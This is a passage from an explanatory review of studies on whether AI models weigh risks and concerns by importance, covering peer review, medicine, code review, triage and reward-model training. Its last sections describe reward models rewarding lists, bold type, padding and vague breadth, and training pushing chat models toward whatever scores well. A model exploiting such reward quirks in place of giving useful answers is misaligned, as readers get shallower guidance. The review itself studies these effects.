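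A difference of 0.38 is less than half the distance from "neutral" to "agree" on the scale. It doesn't show how many reviews had the problem, and human reviews also overemphasize minor issues somewhat. The respondents were volunteers who knew which reviews came from AI, and people who expect a machine to nitpick may notice nitpicking more. However, the same people rated the AI reviews generously on most other criteria, so general hostility is an unlikely explanation.

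The system's design may have contributed. It examined each paper in five stages, which looked separately for problems with the story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. A later stage combined the findings into a review with a detailed list of weaknesses. Presentation got its own search, just as correctness did, which could have made the combined list more even. Biswas and colleagues did not test whether a single prompt to the same model would have produced better emphasis.

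In the same survey, 49% of reviewers and senior researchers agreed that the AI review had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. A review can therefore be long, thorough and overcritical of small things but still lack something important.

Searching for more problems does not necessarily fix this. In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested E3, an AI reviewer built to find as many problems as possible, on 271 papers. They counted how often a review alleged a major flaw when a panel of models thought the reviewer should withdraw or narrow the allegation, and how often a review missed a major flaw or left one unresolved.

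| System | Concerns per paper | Papers with an overstated major concern | Papers with a major omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 17.6 | 15.5% | 14.4% |
| E3 with about three times the computation | 21.9 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| With a step that rechecks each concern | 12.9 | 8.1% | 12.5% |

Extra computation made the list longer and slightly increased the overstatement. Using a similar amount of computation to check existing concerns against the paper before looking for new ones shortened the list by about a quarter without increasing omissions. This is evidence about which concerns get included, and it applies more to false or exaggerated concerns than to true but trivial ones. It suggests that lists are long partly because nothing in the process removes items. However, E3 is a specialized system, and a chatbot answering a single question may behave differently.

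### The amount of criticism and the final score

A reviewer who weighs concerns well should criticize a bad paper more than a good one, but models in 2025 barely did. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, counted the scientific terms, such as names of methods and metrics, in reviews of 1,683 papers. Human reviews contained 50% more of these terms for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o's reviews contained only 5.7% more. Four other models of that period showed similar patterns to GPT-4o.

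This test measures emphasis across papers, not within one list, and only roughly, because a reviewer can report a fatal error in one short sentence with few technical terms. GPT-4o's sections on weaknesses contained 59% fewer scientific terms than the human ones, and the researchers describe the models as too lenient, particularly towards weak papers. People complain of the opposite fault in newer models, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

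More recent models do give better papers higher overall ratings, which are a form of explicit weight. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Of these, 100 had been accepted as talks (the highest honor), 100 had been accepted as posters, and 100 had been rejected. On a scale of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, GPT-5.4 and Claude gave accepted papers a median rating of 6 and rejected papers a median of 4, while Gemini's medians were 8 and 6.

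None of the models gave a 0 or a 10, although human reviewers used both. Nor did any model rate the papers chosen for talks reliably higher than those chosen for posters, while the human medians were 6.5 for talks and 5.33 for posters. Some models similarly bunched their essay marks together in Sunkavalli's results.

But the comparison favors the humans in two ways. The conference based its decisions partly on their reviews, so their ratings were bound to correlate with those decisions. Each paper's human rating is also an average across its reviewers, which reduces the effect of individual quirks and allows values such as 5.33, while each model gave one rating in steps of two. A fairer test would compare the models with a new human reviewer who had no influence on the decision.

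The ratings also apply to whole papers, so they don't show whether the models weighted one concern above another. The prompt made this harder to find out. It included ICLR's advice to reviewers to be "as comprehensive as possible" in listing strong and weak points, and to give one or two key reasons for the recommendation. But the required output had fields for strengths, weaknesses, questions and scores, and none for the key reasons, so a model that followed the format had no obvious place to identify which weakness decided its recommendation.

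The models and humans also included different topics in their written weaknesses. The models more often complained that a paper lacked comparisons with existing methods, and the humans more often raised how much computation a method required. Neither topic is clearly more important than the other, though Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez treat this as a difference in priorities.

### Missed points in medicine

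The most striking claim about misplaced priorities comes from a small medical study, *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026). It used five difficult cases written by clinicians, such as a ruptured artery at a hospital with no vascular surgeon. Each case had a rubric with criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Experts marked whether three models' answers met each of the 184 criteria. The last column below combines the results for all three models.

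| Weight | Number of criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80% | 80% | 90% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27% | 34% | 45% | 36% |
| 4 | 21 | 24% | 38% | 38% | 33% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32% | 32% | 42% | 35% |

The models met 80 to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32 to 42% of the critical ones, which Ismail and colleagues call "an inversion of clinical priority". But the pass rate stays at about a third from weight 3 to weight 5, whereas it should fall steadily if models did worse as the stakes rose. The contrast depends on 11 low-weight criteria, which may have been easy. The models met every criterion about style and seven of the eight about following instructions, and such criteria often carry little weight.

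Part of the pattern also comes from how the researchers chose the cases. They kept a case only if the three models' average score was below 60%. Critical criteria make up about 70% of the total weight in the five rubrics, and trivial ones about 1%, so a case where the models met all the critical criteria would usually have been excluded. This lowered the pass rate for critical criteria, while the rate for trivial ones could still be high.

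All three models missed 55 of the 108 critical criteria, but 33 of those 55 came from a single case about a woman with asthma who was pregnant with twins and had dangerously high blood pressure. In the other four cases, all three missed 22 of 70, or 31%, compared with 51% overall.

Even a true inversion would not show that models list concerns evenly, because many of the critical criteria required a difficult inference. In one case, a blood marker of heart failure had fallen from 1,240 to 680, which was evidence against the diagnosis the patient had arrived with, but none of the models used it. A model can't prioritize a conclusion it hasn't drawn. The rubrics also test only whether an answer includes a point, so an answer that drew the conclusion but put it in the last line of a long table would get full marks.

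One error in the pregnancy case is closer to bad weighting. The drug labetalol lowers blood pressure but can narrow the airways of people with asthma. The clinicians wanted the answer to weigh that danger against the benefit for this patient. The models identified the right concern but treated it as ruling out the drug entirely. This is only one example. A similar error in a plan would be labeling a risk "high" without considering the downsides of avoiding it.

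### Real bugs and other comments in code review

Code review offers a clearer standard, because researchers can use bugs that programmers later found and fixed. *CR-Bench* contains 174 manually checked changes to real programs, each with one known bug. A model judge labels each review comment as identifying the known bug, making another valid point, or being noise. *CR-Bench* tested two models, first with a single pass over the change and then with repeated rounds in which the model looked for bugs it had missed.

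| Reviewer | Comments on the known bug | Other valid comments | Noise | Known bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 3.6% | 80.1% | 16.4% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.2, repeated | 5.1% | 61.0% | 33.9% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 3.5% | 70.8% | 25.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, repeated | 3.2% | 44.5% | 52.3% | 27.6% |

In the first row, only about 1 in 25 of GPT-5.2's comments match a known bug. But each change has only one known bug, and judging by the figures, GPT-5.2 made about 7.6 comments per change. At that rate, even a reviewer that found every known bug would have only about 13% of its comments in the first column. The share of bugs found is therefore more informative, and it is low.

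The middle group can't be used as a count of minor comments either. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that it includes correct reports of other bugs, which could be as serious as the known one. The prompts also told the models to look for actual bugs and ignore style. It is still unknown how many of the valid comments are trivial.

The second version tested four models, each in a single pass and in repeated rounds, plus Google's commercial tool Gemini Code Assist. The best systems again found about a third of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, though the judges rated 78% of its comments as useful, so a programmer could accept most of its suggestions and still not know about the bug.

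When the researchers divided the bugs by severity, two models found a larger share of the severe ones, the opposite of the supposed inversion in medicine. With repeated rounds, GPT-5.2 found 46% of high-severity bugs and 27% of medium ones, and GPT-5-mini found 49% and 26%. Two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, showed no clear difference. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned the severity labels, and severe bugs may be easier to spot. Still, the results don't support the idea that models overlook serious problems in favor of small ones.

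The estimates of noise, meaning comments that aren't useful, are much less reliable. In the first version, repeated rounds cut the share of GPT-5.2's comments that were useful from 84% to 66%. In the second, with the same model as judge, the share rose from 82% to 90%. Ratings of the same comments also varied widely between judges. For GPT-5-mini with repeated rounds, GPT-5.4 rated 97.5% of the comments useful, while DeepSeek V4 Flash rated only 41.7% useful.

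All these results measure only whether models include a concern. Pereira and colleagues had the models label each comment high, medium or low, which could have shown whether a programmer would know what to fix first. But the judge received only the location and text of each comment, so the published scores don't reflect those labels.

### Everyday advice

A limited search found no study that directly measures how evenly models list risks in everyday advice, and the studies above do not cover business plans or safety analysis. Their results apply to a question like the clinic's only by analogy, which could overstate or understate the problem. Peer reviewers are expected to be thorough and to list weaknesses in a separate section, so a model may produce a longer list in a review than it would for an ordinary question. But scientists and programmers can often tell which criticisms are serious.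 A clinic manager who knows little about software relies more on the answer to make that clear, so the same evenness would do more harm.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could write plans that each contain one grave flaw and several small ones, and ask models only what could go wrong. They could then show each answer to people who had not seen the plan and ask them to pick the most serious problem. If an answer listed six risks and readers chose the right one about a sixth of the time, they would be doing no better than guessing, and the list would be completely even. Researchers could compare the results with advice from human experts on the same plans.

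None of the studies above ran this kind of test, even for peer review. They support the narrower claim that AI reviewers of scientific papers often raise important issues but somewhat overemphasize minor ones. It is still unknown whether chatbots usually answer everyday questions with lists that give every item equal weight.

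## Can models rank concerns when asked to?

A model might list risks evenly because it can't rank them by importance, or because it can but doesn't unless prompted. A better prompt helps only in the second case. The evidence suggests that current models have much of the ability to rank risks but often don't use it by default. They separate grave cases from mild ones very well, but they are less reliable when concerns are close in importance or when they have to weigh a likely small harm against an unlikely large one.

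### Emergency triage

The clearest evidence comes from medical triage, which means deciding how urgently patients need care. Ramaswamy and colleagues used written cases to test ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service built on an OpenAI model and released in early 2026. It failed to recommend emergency care in more than half of the clear emergencies. It advised patients with conditions such as diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two.

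*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reused those cases to find out why. A model can miss an emergency because it gives the emergency a low probability, or because it sets too high a bar for sending anyone to the hospital. To tell these apart, the researchers asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care now and, in a separate conversation, for only a yes or no on whether the patient should go to the hospital. The probability question didn't mention costs or actions, so that caution about the decision wouldn't influence the estimate.

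The main analysis used 576 cases, of which 64 were emergencies. It left out 384 cases in which physicians were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the probabilities ranked the cases. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The models scored between 0.95 and 0.99. They included GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health.

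The decisions varied much more than the ordering did. ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of the emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of the other patients to the hospital. Other models, given no instructions about priorities, caught 94 to 100% of the emergencies and needlessly sent 12 to 28% of the other patients.

### Stating the cost of a mistake

Even with a perfectly informed estimate of the probability of an emergency, the decision to refer a patient also depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. Let a needless referral have a loss of 1 and a missed emergency a loss of *c*, and let *p* be the probability of an emergency. Referring the patient has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, because the referral is needless only if there is no emergency. Keeping the patient at home has an expected loss of *p* × *c*. Referring the patient therefore has the lower expected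 loss when *p* × *c* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to *p* > 1/(1 + *c*).

If a missed emergency is 5 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, the patient should go when the chance of an emergency is above 1/6, or about 17%. If it is 10 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose the chance is 12%, and count an unnecessary trip as 1 unit of harm. Going then has an expected harm of 0.88. Staying home has an expected harm of 0.60 at a ratio of 5 and 1.20 at a ratio of 10, so the patient should stay home in the first case and go in the second. Two doctors who agree on the 12% could therefore give opposite advice if they use different ratios.

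Yamin and colleagues put cost ratios from 1:100 to 100:1 into the prompt and told the models to minimize expected cost. At ratios of 5 and 10, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. Lowering the referral threshold alone would normally increase needless referrals. ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than a threshold on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught at the same rate of false alarms. The default decisions therefore seem to have reflected both a high threshold and poor use of the model's ranking of cases.

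The researchers could also infer a model's default cost ratio from its decisions. A model that refers everyone whose chance of an emergency it puts above 9% behaves as if a missed emergency were 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The defaults varied with the model and the amount of reasoning, but they all leaned moderately or strongly toward safety. The underlying model's preferences are therefore a less likely explanation for ChatGPT Health's record. The product's instructions may have contributed, or the model's probability estimates may have been too low.

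Models also differed in how closely they followed a stated ratio. GPT-5.4 followed it even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models followed it when they could reason first but barely responded to it when they couldn't. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but by less than the ratio required, especially at extreme ratios. Giving the models the threshold itself, such as 9%, worked about as well as giving them the ratio.

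Two problems limit how far these results can be relied on. Yamin and colleagues couldn't reproduce ChatGPT Health, because the tested version is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its instructions. Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so the correct threshold could still produce the wrong decision. A hospital could get around this by choosing the threshold that works best on cases its own doctors have reviewed.

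The 64 emergencies appear to come from only four underlying cases, each written in 16 versions that change details such as the patient's race and sex. A larger analysis of 1,248 cases included textbook emergencies and counted the uncertain cases as emergencies. In that analysis, the AUROC for the models in the main comparison was lower, at 0.88 to 0.94, but still far better than guessing.

### From ranking patients to ranking concerns

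Ranking the concerns about one plan is a different task from ranking patients in triage. The triage study treats every missed emergency as equally bad, so ordering patients by probability is enough. The clinic's risks differ in severity, so a model could rank them by probability with a near-perfect AUROC and still put complaints about the screen layout first.

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the clinic's problem. The researchers gave seven models from 2025 a description of a patient and a list of 12 or 13 preventive services, such as advice on diet and exercise. One patient was a 50-year-old smoker with obesity, high blood pressure and poorly controlled diabetes. The models played the part of various physicians and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to discuss each service. The researchers compared these ratings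 with those of 137 real physicians who had taken the same survey in 2017.

With a 40-minute visit, the models and physicians rated a median of 11.5 out of 13 services 4 or 5 for this patient. With only five minutes for prevention, the median fell to 4 services. The shorter list was also better chosen, as the study's estimate of the median gain per selected service rose from 1.10 to 1.42 years of life. The results for the other patient were similar. Telling a model that time is scarce can therefore turn a near-even list into a selective one, even when the model and patient stay the same. Physicians narrowed their choices in the same way, so this effect isn't specific to language models.

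The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.83 with the physicians'. But physicians tend to neglect lifestyle advice despite its large benefits, and the models gave it even lower priority. For the lifestyle services that physicians disagreed about in short visits, 38% of physicians gave a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 9% of the simulated physicians. Even so, four of the seven models chose more beneficial services than the physicians did in three of the four scenarios, though none matched the best possible selection. The prompt supplied the list of services, so the study tests whether models can rank concerns but not whether they would raise them unprompted.

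A harder test is whether models weigh both probability and severity properly. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, asked four models whether to check safety evidence before launching a system such as a fraud detector. The prompts varied how likely a problem was, how severe it would be, and how many points the model would lose by checking. Severity had a large effect. OpenAI's o3 checked in 15% of runs when the possible problem was negligible and in 89% when it was severe. Raising the probability of a problem from 10% to 70% increased checking by at most 21 percentage points in any model.

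The benchmark's scoring implies that probability should matter more. A failed launch loses 150 points and a canceled one loses none, so if every problem leads to failure, finding one in time saves 150 points. When the probability of a problem is 10%, a check saves 15 points on average, so it is worth making if the deduction for checking is 0 or 10 points but not if it is 30 or 60. At 70%, a check saves 105 points on average and is worth making at all four deductions. A model that maximized its expected score would therefore check at two of the four deductions when the probability is 10% and at all four when it is 70%. The comparison is rough because some problems might not cause a failure and one test condition didn't give the deduction as a number. Claude Opus 4.8 also checked almost every time, which left little room for an increase.

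At least 92% of the models' explanations for checking used expected-value reasoning, even though their decisions responded weakly to probability. So an answer may mention likelihood and impact without being based on them. Ranking mostly by severity would barely change the order of the clinic's concerns, but in a plan with a catastrophic but extremely unlikely risk, it could place that risk above a likely and expensive problem.

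### Rating importance

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) provides the main evidence that models lack a usable sense of importance. The researchers had 13 models summarize documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, assuming that a model drops the least important information first. They also asked the models to rate the importance of each topic directly, and collected ratings from human experts. The table gives the correlations between these measures.

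| Comparison | Average | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with repeated summaries | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ratings with repeated ratings | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Ratings with the same model's summaries | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Ratings with human ratings | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Summaries with human ratings | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The models' summaries followed stable priorities, but their ratings matched those priorities poorly. The researchers conclude that models can't access their sense of importance through introspection. The 0.98 is limited evidence of stability, because a baseline that picked content at random scored 0.92. The agreement between repeated summaries is better evidence. They mostly included the same individual claims, scoring about 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

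The weak match with human ratings partly reflects disagreement among the experts, whose ratings correlated with each other at 0.60 for meeting transcripts but only 0.16 for astrophysics papers. However, the models matched human ratings weakly even where the experts agreed more.

The study also contains some evidence in favor of asking, since GPT-4o's direct ratings matched human ratings about twice as well as its summaries did. This comparison favors the ratings somewhat because the human judgments were ratings too. Stronger models generally gave more consistent ratings, and GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

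Newer models still have trouble with rating scales. *Central-tendency bias*, the habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, can bunch scores together the way Sunkavalli found with some essays. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score 597 clock drawings, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment, from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Of the 100 drawings that deserved a 5, GPT-5 gave only 22 a 5 and gave 60 a 4. Of the 97 that deserved a 0, it gave 57 a 1. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet also avoided the extremes, and GPT-5 did so again on a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

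Some of this is unavoidable, because a wrong score for a drawing at either end of the scale can only be too close to the middle. An image model trained specifically for the task also erred toward the middle on 26% of drawings, compared with 34% for GPT-5. Reluctance to give extreme scores doesn't fully explain the rest. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, and to slightly fewer that deserved a 5. Zhang and colleagues take this as proof that the model is willing to use the top score, but it also suggests that the model couldn't tell the two levels apart.

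Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. Removing the medical language, in case it was making the model cautious, increased the overall error.

Not all models have this bias. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), models predicted people's ratings of videos. Qwen's predictions clustered near the middle of the scale, while Gemini's were too low overall but ordered the ratings better.

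### Ranking bug reports and choosing experiments

Ranking software bug reports is closer to ranking the risks in a plan. Pressato, Elmoazen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments*, used GPT-5-mini to find possible bugs in 13 software projects. They picked ten reports from each project using a simple rule that sorted by severity label, then by number of affected operating systems, then by report length. GPT-5-mini then ranked the same ten by impact, scope and urgency. The table compares both orders with a ranking by human annotators. The last column shows the average result for random order.

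| | GPT-5-mini | Rule | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top issue correct | 31% | 15% | 10% |
| Share of the true top three in its top three | 62% | 41% | 30% |
| Share of the true top five in its top five | 66% | 55% | 50% |

In one project, HTTPie, GPT-5-mini had labeled all ten reports "critical". The labels were identical partly because the rule had already selected the most severe reports. All ten also affected every operating system, so the rule sorted them by length and put a security hole that could expose files in seventh place. When asked to compare the reports, GPT-5-mini could rank them usefully, and it put the security hole first, as the annotators did.

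GPT-5-mini identified the top issue in only 4 of the 13 projects, even though it used the same three criteria as the annotators. It is a small model, so larger ones may do better.

Research requires a more demanding kind of prioritizing, because a scientist with limited computing time has to decide which ideas to try first. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks, each with 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor. The models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It probably could not have done this if it had wasted that time on unpromising ideas.

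Human experts were still better at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest of them measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models also depended on clear feedback. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. However, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the scores. *TasteVal* doesn't test the ability to choose which problems to work on.

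Models do worse at judging plans that haven't been tried yet, which is usually what people ask them to do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals in each of the 92 pairs at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the models were close to chance. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so some of the difficulty may be in comparing similar proposals.

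### How much a prompt can fix

No study here compares a model's default list for an everyday plan with the same model's ranking of those concerns, so we don't know how much of the evenness is habit. It probably depends on how much the concerns differ in importance. If a model gives untested backups and an ugly screen equal space, the most likely cause is habit, because models easily make distinctions that large when asked. If it gives the backups and the dosage bug equal space, it may be unable to tell which matters more. Equal treatment would do less harm in that case, and experts might also disagree on the order.

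This suggests asking for a decision instead of a list. The clinic's manager could say there is time to fix only two problems before the move, and ask which two to fix and what can wait. As in the preventive-care study, the limit makes it necessary to leave things out. The manager could also say how bad each outcome would be, for example that losing the records would be far worse than a month's delay. The triage results suggest that capable models will use this information, though not always as strongly as instructed. Such a prompt can't supply a risk that the model missed, and missed risks were the larger problem in the medical and code-review studies.

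Asking a model to rank concerns also tends to work better than asking it to score their severity. *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that finds problems in software interfaces. The tool's developers first had the model rate each problem's severity, but too many ratings were identical, so they had it rank the problems against one another instead. But a strict ranking also separates concerns that are about equal, so the manager should ask the model to point out near-ties.

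For an important decision, the manager could have the model compare the risks two at a time, which takes 15 comparisons for six risks. The answers may contradict one another in a loop, with the model ranking the backups above the dosage bug, the dosage bug above vendor delay, and vendor delay above the backups. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting these three-way loops. Six risks can produce at most eight, and the *coefficient of consistency* is 1 minus the observed fraction of that maximum, so one loop gives 0.875.

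They also recommend repeating the whole process, because a model can be consistent within one run but produce a different order in the next. In their tests on emergency triage and housing for homeless people, Llama's answers were the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings were the most stable across runs. Neither check can detect a mistake that a model makes every time.

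## Do raters and reward models favour lists and broad coverage?

Models can often rank concerns when asked, so their default lists may result partly from what training rewards. People who compare chatbot answers tend to prefer lists, and reward models tend to score lists higher. Reward models also tend to give high scores to answers that mention many points without developing any, though the expert readers in one study did not favour such answers. Both tendencies could encourage long, shallow lists of risks. But the experiments vary an answer's format, length or level of detail, and none tests whether raters prefer an even list to a ranked one.

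### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

Most reward models rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If *d* is answer A's score minus answer B's, and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, then:

P(labeler prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

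Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the data used to train several popular reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Under the formula, that rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, the penalty for moving away from the starting model uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A number called β (beta) sets its strength. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard solution for the model that best balances reward against this penalty:

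new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a structured answer by exp(0.64 / β). If β is 0.1, the odds increase about 600-fold, so a model that wrote structured answers half the time before training writes them more than 99% of the time afterward. The table shows the results for other values of β and for a model that rarely wrote lists before training.

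| β | Structured answers, starting from 50% | Structured answers, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 98.5% |

A model that starts from an even split ends up matching the annotators' own rate only when β is 1. A value of 0.1 is illustrative but not extreme, since Lamparth and colleagues trained their models with 0.02. But the value of β means little by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

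The calculation also assumes that the gap of 0.64 is the same for every question and that structure caused it. In real pairs, the structured answer may also have been more complete or more accurate. Or annotators may have wanted a list for about two-thirds of the questions and prose for the rest. If the reward model learned which questions call for a list, training would lead the chat model to use lists about two-thirds of the time, with no amplification. Training amplifies the preference only if the reward model learns to score lists higher regardless of the question.

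*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that a reward model can learn a bonus for lists from very little data. The researchers trained a model on about 71,600 pairs of answers, after removing every pair that contained a list. Shown two answers that were identical except for list formatting, the model favored the list 51% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs in which the list always won (0.14% of the data) raised this to 71.5%, and adding about 500 (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%.

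The bias also carried over into chat models. A version of Llama 3 used lists and bold type more often after training with these reward models, even when the reward model's data had contained neither. The effect was strongest with methods that repeatedly score the chat model's newest answers, because the model can keep moving toward whatever scores well. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding formatting is much easier than improving the content.

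GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the version with bold type in 89.5% of pairs and the version with a list in about 76%. Rewarding bold regardless of what it marks encourages a model to bold every item's label, so bold no longer marks the most serious risk.

### Preferences for structure, length and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues also ran a more controlled test to separate people's preferences from those of the models that judge answers. They made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They used 100 questions for each feature, and three people judged each pair.

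The paper reports two measures. *Skew* is the share of pairs in which a model favors the version with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. "Disagreement" is a clearer name for the second measure, because it is unrelated to the calibration of probabilities. A model that chose at random would differ from the human majority about half the time.

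The four reward models favored the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. People chose it about as often, and their choices differed from the models' on only about 15% of pairs. The models' preference for lists therefore comes from human preferences, which they reproduce fairly accurately.

Reward models and people differed more on the other features. Reward models favored the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Averaged over all five features, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. This average understates the contrast for the other four features because it includes structure, which people liked.

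The test of vagueness comes closest to the problem of even lists because it compares covering many points briefly with covering the most relevant one in depth. To make an answer vaguer, GPT-4o was prompted to touch on "a wider range of related aspects" without giving much detail about any. To make an answer less vague, it was prompted to give more depth on the aspect "most relevant to the query" at about the same length. Reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half, which is worse than guessing.

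In the paper's published example, the question is how researchers have studied generating clarifying questions. People preferred an answer that describes the main technical developments. The models preferred one that lists eight labeled aspects, from "Data Utilization" to "Ongoing Challenges", with a few general words on each. A reader would learn almost nothing from it about which development mattered most. But the vague answer is also a list and the specific one is prose, so this pair does not fully separate the effect of breadth from that of format.

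Another weakness of the human judgments on vagueness is that three of the paper's authors made them. Crowd workers judged the other four features, but the vagueness questions were about language-processing research and required expertise. The three authors knew what the study was about, and specialists may be unusually impatient with generalities. A non-specialist such as the clinic's manager might find a broad answer reassuringly thorough. People do seem to like lists. The models that judge answers seem to favour many shallow claims more than people do, but the evidence for this difference is thinner.

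The study also tested three chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) as judges. Their judgments differed most from people's on length and vagueness. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may judge differently.

### How the preference for length has changed

Naming another risk makes an answer longer, so a preference for length could reward padding, broader coverage or both. Zhang and colleagues analyzed real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, and found that the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Crowd workers disliked the longer versions in the controlled test, which suggests that the Chatbot Arena users were mostly responding to the extra content, not the extra words. But neither result shows whether users would want a fifth and sixth risk after the four largest.

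*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether LLM judges prefer padded lists. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding any information, and placed the rephrased items before the originals, so that five items became ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each judged the padded answer better in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%). GPT-4 made this mistake in only two.

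Later judges vary more. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred answers with added filler, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude leaned slightly toward the shorter version. All of them preferred a complete answer to a truncated one.

Comparisons of LLM judges with people also give mixed results. On questions about scientific literature, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that every LLM judge it tested had a length bias, while people had no reliable length preference. In *DSArena* (2026), which compared reports written by data-analysis agents, people chose the wordier report 2.9 percentage points more often than the judges did. Compared with people, the judges gave more weight to statistical justification and less to visual clarity and presentation.

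Some reward models are now biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem along with a correct answer that was either short or padded. An older model was far more likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, were more likely to choose it when it was short, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A general preference for length is therefore a weaker explanation for today's even lists than for those of 2023.

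All five reward models also penalized expressed uncertainty. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 points. This could affect how language models rank risks, though Fein and colleagues did not test that. An honest reply to the clinic might say that the backups are probably the largest risk but the dosage bug is close. If reward models penalize the "probably", they encourage a model either to rank the risks with false certainty or to list all six without comparing them.

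### Removing the biases from reward models

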